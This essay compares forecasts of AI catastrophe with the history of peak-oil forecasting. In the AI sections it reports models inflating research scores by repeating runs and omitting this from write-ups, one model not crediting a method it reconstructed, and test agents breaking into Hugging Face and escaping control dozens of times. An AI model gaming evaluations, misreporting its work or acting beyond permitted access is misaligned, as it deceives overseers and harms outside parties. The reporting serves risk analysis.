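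This reply shows that language models understand what people want, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about the systems' own goals. A con artist can understand what an honest person would do without wanting to do it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will not make it try to win, even after it has learned what people mean by "good". But a system that understands morality and has had long training in acting on it is more promising than the agent with the bucket, and the book's near-certainty takes little account of that difference.

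A more serious reply is that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and Thorstad grants that developers will build systems with flaws of that size. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Showing that training is imprecise does not show that its errors are usually that large. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a small error matters more as a system gains power, because the system can then remake the world to suit its aims. But that answer assumes that training gets concern for people wrong.

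Developers could also train against power-seeking directly. Carlsmith thought this might help a lot, but warned that penalising a system for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies its overseers would detect. Relevant experiments come later in the report. The central number in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the chance that ordinary training leaves a very capable system with aims bad enough to be fatal. They put it close to 1, based on analogy and reasoning rather than a measured rate.

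### The intelligence explosion

None of these arguments requires AI to improve suddenly, and Carlsmith avoided assuming that it would. An intelligence explosion would leave people less time to notice and correct failures. Whether such an explosion can happen depends on a quantity that economists have tried to measure.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a standard economic model of innovation:

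growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work a given amount of computing power can do. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ gives the effect of adding effort at any one moment, and β describes how much harder improvement becomes as the software gets better. The returns parameter r is λ/β. If λ is 1, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

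If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, each improvement still adds to the research effort, but the remaining problems get harder faster than the effort grows, so progress slows. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

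| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4.4 times as long | about 740,000 |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times as long | 21 |
| 1 | the same | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 |

When r is 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take only about nine years. Real software would reach physical limits first, so the model describes only the start of an explosion. The model also assumes that hardware stays constant. If the stock of computers grew as well, progress could accelerate even with r somewhat below 1.

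The exponent β makes this a depletion argument. The oil explorers Hubbert studied found less oil per foot of drilling as they used up the big fields, and researchers make less progress per hour as they use up the easy ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this effect "fishing out". In the oil debate, the people who feared catastrophe relied on depletion and their critics relied on ingenuity. In the AI debate, those who expect an intelligence explosion need ingenuity to outrun depletion, while a sceptic who extrapolates from the falling yield of ideas risks the kind of error Hubbert made when he left out shale.

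Epoch AI got its best estimate of r from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run. The estimate was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the range within two standard errors is 0.53 to 1.13. Under the table's assumptions, ten doublings would take about 550 years if r is 0.53 and about seven years if r is 1.13.

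Epoch AI's middle estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision and programs for solving logic problems, were above 1, but each used a single data point for progress. Other economists had found about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. In a 2025 review of such evidence for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

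Critics doubt that research effort is the only input that matters. AI researchers test their ideas in experiments that need a great deal of computing power, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of computers might spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* shows that an explosion also requires labour to be a good substitute for computing power. Its estimates from leading AI companies support opposite conclusions about whether this condition holds, depending on whether the calculation allows for the growing size of frontier models.

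Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some earlier studies underestimated software progress and also left out the computing bottleneck. Correcting the first error makes an intelligence explosion look more likely, while correcting the second makes it look less likely. Epoch AI does not say which correction matters more. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the whole disagreement to flawed data and models. The estimates cluster near the threshold of 1 and are too imprecise to show which side of it AI research is on.

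### Can AI do the research?

The model assumes that AI does all the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested part of that assumption for Epoch AI. They asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a way to improve an existing model through further training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI processors and no internet access.

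On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for the extra time and excluded gains that broke the rules. Even that 15% seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky variation would make their methods look better, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

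Newer models did better, apparently because they had learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reconstructing the method, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Carrying out a good idea was therefore a separate difficulty from thinking of one.

The test covers one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can do parts of the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how a model handled the later stages of another model's training after a rather vague instruction. But running an established kind of project is different from inventing a new one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended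 AI research* drew a similar distinction from two case studies, noting that most benchmarks use narrow tasks whose success is easy to check. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. According to the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue as of late November 2026.

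A model that matched the human method would show that AI can do the work, but it would still not settle the value of r, which concerns how quickly the work gets harder.

### Which quantities has anyone measured?

Researchers have measured some of the quantities that an intelligence explosion would depend on. They have a value of r, the returns to research effort, for a chess program, rough values for a few other kinds of software, and scores for AI models on particular research tasks. These are real data about related kinds of work, much as Hubbert's drilling records were real data about one kind of oil. For the AI research that would matter most, r is still an extrapolation.

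The other arguments depend on numbers that are judgements. Carlsmith called his probabilities subjective and unstable, and they resemble the "largely intuitive" estimates of recoverable oil that Hubbert had to use in 1956. Hubbert could replace those estimates within a few years because every well added to the record. AI developers have no equally clear record. There is no agreed unit for how bad an aim is, and a system that behaves well in a test may have good aims or bad aims that it has reason to hide.

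The lack of measurement also matters more here than it did for the American peak, because changing the estimate of ultimately recoverable oil hardly moved that peak's date. Even if we grant Carlsmith's first two premises, his total ranges from under 1% to about 40% depending on the figures for premises 3 and 5, and r has different consequences above and below 1. Thorstad's objections show that the arguments for power-seeking are incomplete, which is a good reason to reject near-certainty of catastrophe. But to justify a figure close to zero, a sceptic would need evidence about how often training produces dangerous aims, and neither side can get that evidence from the theorems.

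## Prices, substitutes and whether AI risk corrects itself

While Hubbert focused on how much oil was in the ground, economists considered what its owners would do with it. They expected scarcity to correct itself, because rising prices would spread the remaining oil over time and bring in substitutes before it ran out. Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over whether dangerous AI would prompt a similar correction.

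### Why economists expected scarcity to limit itself

Harold Hotelling, an American economist and statistician, worked out the theory in 1931. Unlike money in a bank, oil in the ground earns no interest, so an owner gains from keeping it only if its value rises. That value is the net price, meaning the market price minus the cost of extracting one more barrel. Hotelling's result, as stated in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009), is that the net price in a competitive market must rise at the rate of interest.

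Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel, costs $20 to extract, and the interest rate is 5%. An owner who sells today and banks the net price of $40 will have $42 in a year. If everyone expects a net price of $45 next year, owners do better to wait, so they hold oil back and today's price goes up. If everyone expects $41, they sell more now and today's price falls. The market settles only when next year's expected net price is 5% above today's. If extraction still costs $20, the net price reaches $79 after 14 years, and buyers pay $99.

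If a substitute becomes worth buying at about that price, customers switch to it, and owners who foresee the switch plan to sell their oil before then. The price rises by less than 4% a year until the switch. If geologists find that there is less oil than people thought, owners expect higher prices later and hold back oil now. This raises the price, so buyers start to economise long before any shortage.

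Hotelling's rule predicted oil prices badly. After the price rises of the 1970s, forecasters routinely used it to predict that prices would keep rising, but they collapsed in 1986. In February 1999 oil was cheap enough that an Oklahoma cartoonist drew it competing with bottled water for the lowest price. Kronenberg (2008) concludes that the evidence clearly refutes the rule in its simplest form, which assumes free extraction and perfect information. Economists can add changing costs and surprises to the model, but it is then much less useful for predicting whether prices will rise or fall. Hotelling also assumed a known, fixed stock of oil, much as Hubbert did.

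Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw oil reserves as an inventory that companies renew by investing, as a shop restocks its shelves, rather than as a fixed stock. No company has a reason to pay now to locate and prove a barrel it will not sell for forty years. The size of reserves therefore shows how much companies have chosen to invest, and a lasting rise in the cost of replacing each barrel would be the sign of real scarcity.

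Deming (2000), in *Oil*, cites a study by the geologist Peter McCabe that fits this view. For 80 years, American reserves stayed between 10 and 18 years' supply at the production rates of the time, so dividing reserves by annual output would almost always have suggested that the oil would run out within two decades. According to *Hotelling's Theorem*, the chief geologist of the USGS predicted in the 1920s that it would run out by 1934. The steady ratio is limited evidence for this view, however, because it also holds when reserves and output shrink together, as they did in the United States for decades after 1970.

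Erich Zimmermann, an economist who wrote a standard text on resources in 1933, said that "resources are not, they become," meaning that a substance becomes a resource only when people learn to use it. Deming illustrates this with a pyramid, in which the small top is cheap, high-quality oil and the wider layers below are larger deposits of poorer quality. Conventional oil and gas make up less than 5% of the hydrocarbons in sedimentary rock, even when coal is excluded. Estimates of the total grow as people start using the lower layers. In 1920 the USGS put the world's recoverable oil at 60 billion barrels, but by 1998 the world had produced 800 billion and held another 850 billion in reserve.

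Zimmermann's point explains how a resource can grow, but it doesn't predict when. Deming puts limestone and water at the base of his pyramid because chemists could in principle make fuel from them, but that possibility doesn't provide petrol this year. He also cited a project to extract oil from Australian shale as a sign of what was coming, but the project closed in 2004. The claim that new techniques will someday supply more oil is as hard to refute as the claim that oil production must someday peak.

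### How high prices produced shale oil

Crude oil cost about $30 a barrel in 2003 and briefly more than $140 in July 2008. The increase gave companies a reason to try shale, whose pores are so small and so poorly connected that the oil barely flows. An ordinary vertical well touches very little of the shale because it passes straight through a thin layer.

Combining two existing techniques solved the problem. Oil companies had fractured rock by pumping in high-pressure fluid since the 1940s, and they had drilled wells that turn sideways since the 1980s. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, spent most of the 1980s and 1990s learning to fracture a gas-bearing shale cheaply, using mainly water and sand. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 and applied its method to horizontal wells, which turned inside the shale and ran along it for a mile or so. Crews fractured each well one section at a time,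 and the sand held the cracks open.

High gas prices paid for these early wells, and soon there was so much gas that its price slumped. Oil prices recovered faster from the financial crisis, so companies moved their rigs to shales that held oil, in North Dakota and southern Texas. American oil output began to rise in 2009.

The cost of a well rose at first, because companies were competing for the same rigs and crews, and then fell. A study for the US Energy Information Administration found that a typical onshore well cost 25–30% less in 2015 than in 2012. Companies were also getting more oil from each well by drilling farther horizontally and fracturing more sections. When the oil price dropped from above $100 in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, US output dipped, then resumed growing at about half the old price. Drillers could still use what they had learned at $100 a barrel, so the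 oil that high prices had turned into a resource remained one after prices fell.

The pessimists were right on several points. Output took about six years of rising prices to respond. World output hardly grew between 2005 and 2008 although the price nearly doubled, and many pessimists took that for the peak. Sorrell and colleagues estimated that output from existing fields declines by 4% a year. At that rate, the fields would lose almost a fifth of their output in five years, so a delay of that length matters if nothing else fills the gap. Investors also bore much of the cost. The consultancy Deloitte calculated in 2020 that American shale companies had spent about $300 billion more than they had earned over the previous decade.

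High prices alone did not produce the American shale boom. American landowners usually own the oil beneath them and can lease it quickly, and the country had rigs, pipelines and willing lenders. Poland also had shale and high gas prices, but the large foreign companies that drilled there gave up within a few years. A commentary on Project Syndicate, written before the effect of shale was clear, argued that the short-term danger to supply came from obstacles to investment, such as sanctions and uncertain policy, rather than from a lack of oil.

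### The argument from energy return

The pessimists' best reply was that no price could make some oil worth extracting. Energy return on energy invested, or EROI, is the energy a fuel delivers divided by the energy used to get it. At an EROI of 1, producing a barrel of oil uses as much energy as the barrel delivers. A higher oil price doesn't help, because the driller's own fuel becomes more expensive too. Hubbert had argued along these lines, and the ecologist Charles Hall later made EROI a field of study.

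The share of energy left over for everything else is 1 − 1/EROI, which is 97% at an EROI of 30, 90% at 10, 80% at 5 and 50% at 2. A fall from 30 to 10 would have little effect on society, but a fall from 5 to 2 would be ruinous. Pessimists expected shale's EROI to be near the steep part of this curve. A shale well needs millions of gallons of water and thousands of tons of sand, and its output typically drops by more than half in the first year, so companies must keep drilling to maintain production.

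The reasoning was valid but relied on a wrong number. Adam Brandt, an engineer at Stanford University, and his colleagues studied thousands of wells in North Dakota's Bakken shale and estimated in 2015 that they returned about 29 units of energy for each unit used. Such figures depend on which inputs the analyst counts, but even a third of that return would leave about 90% of the energy for other uses. Some of the lowest figures, around 2, came from studies of oil shale, a rock that must be heated to yield oil.

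EROI also counts all energy as equivalent, although buyers value some forms more than others. Deming describes plants that turn natural gas into liquid fuel in places with no gas pipeline. The plants lose energy, but they can make money because the gas had no other buyer. So a low EROI makes a fuel pointless only when the energy going in is as useful as the energy coming out. The pessimists' argument depended on the EROI of shale, which they had treated as fixed by geology before anyone had measured it at scale.

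### Who gains from making AI safer

An oil shortage raises prices, which rewards anyone who helps relieve the shortage, and the reward grows as it worsens. With AI, the largest rewards go to whoever builds the most capable system. Making AI safer is also profitable, but only to the extent that customers, courts or governments make it so.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case that AI risk will correct itself. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New methods take time to become products, and products take time to come into wide use. A hospital, for example, has to test a system, retrain its staff and settle who is liable before it lets the system make decisions. People discover many failures during that delay, while the stakes are still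 low.

They also argue that unsafe products tend to lose out to safer ones, and give self-driving cars as an example. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later shut the service down. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

Critics replied that adoption was already much faster than this suggests. Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, pointed to people who use AI at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. In a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of that scenario's authors agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Slow adoption is therefore a reason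 to expect correction of the systems that exist now, but both sides accept that this reason might not hold for the systems that the argument for catastrophe is about.

A pessimist has another reason to doubt the correction. Hotelling's patient owner can wait because the oil will still be there next year. When several companies drill into one underground reservoir, any barrel that one leaves may flow to a neighbour's well, so they all pump as fast as they can. That happened in the East Texas field in 1931. The price fell to around ten cents a barrel, and the governor sent in the National Guard to stop production. Every producer would have gained from a limit on all of them, but would have lost by limiting only its own output. Ocean fisheries have the same problem because the fish have no owner who would gain by waiting. AI companies are in a similar position if a cautious one loses customers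 and researchers to the rest.

The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product and have no influence over its maker. Customers also can't complain about failures that a system hides from them. Finally, every correction described so far came after something had gone wrong. Cruise's failure was limited to one accident. If a failure left people unable to respond, they would learn of the problem too late to correct it.

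### The test of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

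Slow adoption could not have prevented this, because the models were experimental and no customer had adopted them. Customer pressure did little to help either. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument covers product failures, and this failure happened during development.

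The response was nevertheless quick. By 3 August a coalition of 15 states was demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was pausing its most advanced training and moving resources to safety. Alabama then opened its own investigation (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI changed course within about a month, whereas oil drillers took years to respond to a price signal. But OpenAI's own monitoring had missed the attack, and the correction began because the victim noticed it and could report it.

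California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. It objects that governments, businesses and the public are paying to protect themselves from the company's experiments. If the state wins, OpenAI would bear some of that cost, which is roughly the effect a price would have. The amount is unclear, because the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation and the total depends on how a court counts violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

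California's claims about what OpenAI disclosed bear more directly on whether AI risk corrects itself. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that its subpoenas had produced only "a smattering of publicly available information". Anyone can look up the price of oil, but the company that causes an AI failure may be the only one that knows about it, and it has reasons to keep quiet.

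On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call these limits a way to preserve humanity's control over its future. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want shared rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. They said their own pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

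This is the position of the East Texas producers, who wanted a limit on everyone. Texas got its limit when state and federal officials enforced quotas. OpenAI's proposal does not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

One possible measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before the later stages of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity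 fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 while ability changed greatly.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scales are not comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous route. Hubbert's estimate of American oil similarly left out shale.

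Anthropic's record shows how competition weakens a promise to stop. In 2023 it committed to pausing development if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. The argument may be correct, but it implies that a company cannot be relied on to correct itself alone.

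Anthropic has still slowed down a little. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better sign than a pause after a break-in. The delay is short, though, and Anthropic decides when it ends.

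Amodei wants laws that would bind every company, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Outside evaluators would help with hidden failures, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In an early trial of such access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help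 other AI developers move faster.

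## Peak-oil forecasts checked against production

Pessimists about oil forecast that production in particular regions would peak and decline, and that world production would soon follow. Published output matched the regional forecasts much better than the global ones.

### The United States

American output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, or 9.6 million a day. Hubbert's higher curve had predicted a peak that year of about 3 billion, which was the right date but a little low. Output then fell for most of the next 38 years, with a partial recovery when Alaskan oil reached the market, and was 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. A bell curve implies a steeper decline. With a URR of 200 billion barrels and early growth of 6% a year, the logistic equation gives about 1.2 billion barrels for 2008. Most of the difference was the Alaskan and offshore oil that Hubbert's defenders point to.

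Few people worried about that gap at the time. Deming notes that the National Academy of Sciences called Hubbert's theory a "mathematical proof" in a 1990 tribute.

Shale drilling then reversed the decline. Output reached 4.0 billion barrels in 2018, passing the 1970 peak, and 4.5 billion in 2019. Deming calculates that the 2019 figure was more than 13 times the value on Hubbert's central curve for that year and more than six times the value on his higher curve. After a dip during the pandemic, output rose to 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, more than 40% above the 1970 level. In October 2026, with the Hormuz crisis keeping prices high, the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) raised its forecast for the year from 13.8 million to 13.9 million barrels a day and projected 14.3 million for 2027.

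Hubbert's estimate does worse against cumulative output than against the annual figures. Americans had produced 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021 and have now produced about 258 billion. The total will pass 260 billion in 2026. The annual figures imply that it passed Hubbert's upper estimate of 200 billion in about 2010, when shale oil production had barely begun. About 16 billion of those barrels came from Alaska, which was outside the area he had studied, so a defender can say that his limit still held for that area at that point, though it was passed soon afterward.

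### Forecasts for the world

Geologists were forecasting oil peaks long before Hubbert. In 1919 David White, chief geologist of the USGS, wrote that American output would probably peak within about three years. Output more than doubled over the next decade. The table compares some of the best-known later forecasts for world oil with actual production.

| Forecast | Year given for the peak | World output in that year (million barrels a day) | How far 2025 output exceeded it |
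|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | about 2000 | 77 | 38% |
| Hubbert, 1974 | 1995 | 70 | 51% |
| Campbell, 1989 | 1989 | 66 | 61% |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | before 2010 | 85 (2009) | 25% |
| Deffeyes, 2001 | about 2005 | 85 | 25% |
| Energy Watch Group, 2007 | 2006 | 85 | 25% |
| Campbell's association, January 2008 | 2010 | 87 | 22% |
| British industry taskforce, 2008 | by 2013 | 91 (2013) | 16% |

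The figures are rounded and cover all liquid fuels, including biofuels, as the IEA counts them. The comparison derives its 2025 figure of 106 million barrels a day from the IEA's 2026 forecast, which expected output to fall by 4.3 million barrels a day to 102 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast amid Hormuz disruption* (2026).

In 1956 Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but production passed that rate in 1967, long before the forecast peak date. By 1969 he had raised his estimate of ultimately recoverable resources (URR) and drawn a higher curve, which peaked around 2000 at 37 billion barrels a year, about 100 million a day. Consumption never grew that fast. In 1974 he said the peak would come in 1995 "if current trends continue", but they did not. After the price shock of 1979, world output fell by about 9 million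 barrels a day in four years, because drivers bought more efficient cars and power stations and households switched to other fuels. Output took more than a decade to recover. Part of Hubbert's error was therefore overestimating demand, and the oil left unburned in the 1980s was still available later.

In 1998 Campbell and the French petroleum engineer Jean Laherrère published "The End of Cheap Oil" in *Scientific American*. They put the URR of conventional oil at about 1,800 billion barrels and expected output to start falling before 2010. Cumulative production was 1,128 billion barrels through 2007, and adding about 29 billion a year since then brings it to roughly 1,650 billion. Excluding some 50 billion barrels of shale oil and oil sands leaves 1,600 billion, or 89% of their estimate. On a logistic curve, production is down to about two-fifths of its peak rate by the time 89% of the URR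 has been extracted. Conventional output has fallen far less than that, so the URR must be considerably larger than 1,800 billion barrels.

Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, was the most confident of the group. In 2001 he extrapolated past output and reserves to a URR of 2,120 billion barrels and put the peak at about 2005, with a range from 2003 to 2006. He wrote, "No educated guesses go in," and added that nothing plausible could postpone the peak until 2009. For several years he seemed right. World output of crude oil, excluding biofuels and liquids from natural gas, stayed between about 72 and 75 million barrels a day from 2005 to 2011. In late 2009 Deffeyes still thought it unlikely that output would ever return to its 2005 level. By 2018 output had reached 83 million barrels a day.

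Campbell moved his date more often. He dated the world peak to 1989, then 2004, then 2010. In 2007 and 2008 his association's newsletters gave 2011, then 2010, then 2007, the last from the Irish branch's revised model. None of these revisions changed the argument, and the URR estimate did not grow enough to explain why the previous date had failed.

### How well the bell curve fits

A forecast can fail because its URR is wrong or because output does not follow the assumed curve. Adam Brandt tested the curve in *Testing Hubbert* (2007). He collected output records from 139 regions, ranging from US states to whole continents, and fitted six shapes to each record. Three were symmetric, with output rising and falling along a bell curve, straight lines or exponentials. The other three were the same shapes, except that output could fall at a different rate from the rise.

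The bell curve fitted best overall among the symmetric shapes, but straight lines or exponentials fitted better in many regions, and some regions followed no simple shape. Brandt also found no sign that large regions followed a bell curve more closely than small ones, which counts against Hubbert's argument that the ups and downs of many fields cancel out.

His most useful result was that output had grown faster than it later fell in more than nine out of ten regions that had passed a peak. Weighted by output, average growth was nearly 8% a year and average decline was 2.6%. Someone who expected output to fall as fast as it had risen would therefore have expected it to halve in less than nine years, whereas at the average rate of decline it takes about 27. The slower decline weakens the argument that a peak leads to collapse, but not the argument that output will peak.

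Output in some countries fell faster than the average. British output peaked in 1999 at about 2.9 million barrels a day and was below 1 million by 2013, a fall of roughly 8% a year. Norway's output peaked in 2001 and fell by nearly half over the next 12 years. Most of both countries' oil comes from offshore platforms that are expensive to run, so companies have less reason to keep a weak field going than the owner of a small well in Ohio does.

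Even in the North Sea, simple extrapolation underestimated oil production. In *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK*, Fiévet, Forró and colleagues (2014) modelled each field separately instead of fitting one curve to a country's total. They extrapolated each field's decline, corrected it by the average error the same method would have made in earlier years, and simulated the discovery of new fields. Their forecasts of oil extracted by 2030 were 45% higher for Norway and 66% higher for Britain than the standard method's. In tests that started from 2008 data, their method also matched later output more closely.

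Small fields were the hardest to forecast. Companies had already found most of the large North Sea fields, so the logistic curve for those had begun to level off and its ceiling could be estimated from the data. Discoveries of small fields were still rising, and a wide range of ceilings fitted them equally well. Fiévet and colleagues explain that nobody can determine the ceiling of a logistic curve until growth has begun to slow. They instead assumed that explorers find fields at random, with larger fields more likely to turn up first, and worked out which totals would best explain the order of discovery. Cost also limits which fields are worth developing. Norway's Gaupe field took $380 million to develop, and its oil was worth about $120 million at $100 a barrel.

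Sorrell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about curve-fitting in their 2009 review of more than 500 studies. When they applied it to ten regions, the estimated URR changed with the formula and the length of the record, and they found that such methods had tended to underestimate URR. They still thought that any forecast of a conventional peak after 2030 was "at best optimistic and at worst implausible". So far, that judgement has held up better than any forecast in the table, mainly because they claimed less, giving a range of two decades and covering only conventional oil.

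### What the pessimists got right

The IEA came to agree with the pessimists about conventional crude. Its *World Energy Outlook* for 2010 put the peak at 70 million barrels a day in 2006, and in 2011 its chief economist, Fatih Birol, said that crude output had already peaked. With later data the agency moved the peak to 2008, at 69.5 million, and estimated in 2018 that output had since dropped by about 2.5 million. That fall of under 4% in nine years is closer to a plateau than to the decline that Campbell and Laherrère had described.

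Total output kept rising because of shale and oil sands. Between 2005 and 2018, world crude output including both grew by about 9 million barrels a day. The United States added almost 6 million and Canada's oil sands about 2 million. The rest of the world added only about 1 million on balance, even though the price was above $100 a barrel for much of that time. Without the American boom, Deffeyes's forecast might still look accurate.

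The optimists' forecasts from the same period also failed. In 2002 the IEA assumed an oil price of about $21 a barrel until 2010 and projected demand of 120 million barrels a day by 2030. The actual price in 2010 was about $80, and the agency's current projections for 2030 are near 102 million. In 2005 the consultancy Cambridge Energy Research Associates expected world production capacity to reach 101 million barrels a day by 2010. Output that year was 87 million, and spare capacity made up only a small part of the difference. Official forecasters had assumed that supply would expand to meet whatever demand they projected, at a modest price.

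The pessimists were right about decline rates as well. In September 2025 the IEA published a study of about 15,000 oil and gas fields. Output from conventional oil fields past their peaks was falling by an average of 5.6% a year, close to the 6.5% that Sorrell and colleagues had estimated. The giant onshore fields of the Middle East lost less than 2% a year, and small offshore fields in Europe lost more than 15%. If companies stopped investing in existing fields, world oil output would drop by about 8% a year, more than halving in a decade. Nearly 90% of company spending on oil and gas production since 2019 went to offsetting decline.

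Shale raised output but made this problem worse, because shale wells decline so quickly. The IEA estimated that the yearly loss without investment had grown from just under 4 million barrels a day in 2010 to 5.5 million. The industry has to replace more lost output each year than it did at the height of the peak oil movement, and so far it has managed to.

### How both sides read the same data

Pessimists and optimists often agreed about the numbers but disagreed about how to classify them. One long dispute was over which year to assign revised estimates of a field's size. Suppose a company finds a field in 1960, estimates that it holds 1 billion barrels, and raises the estimate to 2 billion in 2000. An optimist records the extra billion as an addition to reserves in 2000, while a pessimist adds it to the discoveries of 1960, when the company found the oil. The first method shows that reserves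 keep growing, and the second shows that discoveries peaked in the 1960s and have declined since.

Like other optimistic accounts, *Whatever happened to Peak Oil?*, an essay for New Zealand's association of economists (NZAE), points out that known reserves have grown for 40 years while output rose, which should not happen if a shortage is close. Campbell argued that some of this growth existed only on paper. In the late 1980s several OPEC members raised their stated reserves by a total of around 300 billion barrels without announcing matching discoveries, at a time when larger reserves could justify a larger export quota.

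Backdating is the right way to test whether explorers are finding less oil, but it is misleading about the total, because companies have had less time to raise their estimates for recent discoveries. In 2000 the USGS estimated that between 1995 and 2025 companies would discover 649 billion barrels of conventional oil outside the United States and add another 612 billion there by revising their estimates for known fields. Timothy Klett and colleagues at the agency checked progress after eight years, or 27% of the period. Discoveries had reached only 11% of the estimate, as the pessimists would have expected, but revisions had reached 28%, almost exactly on schedule.

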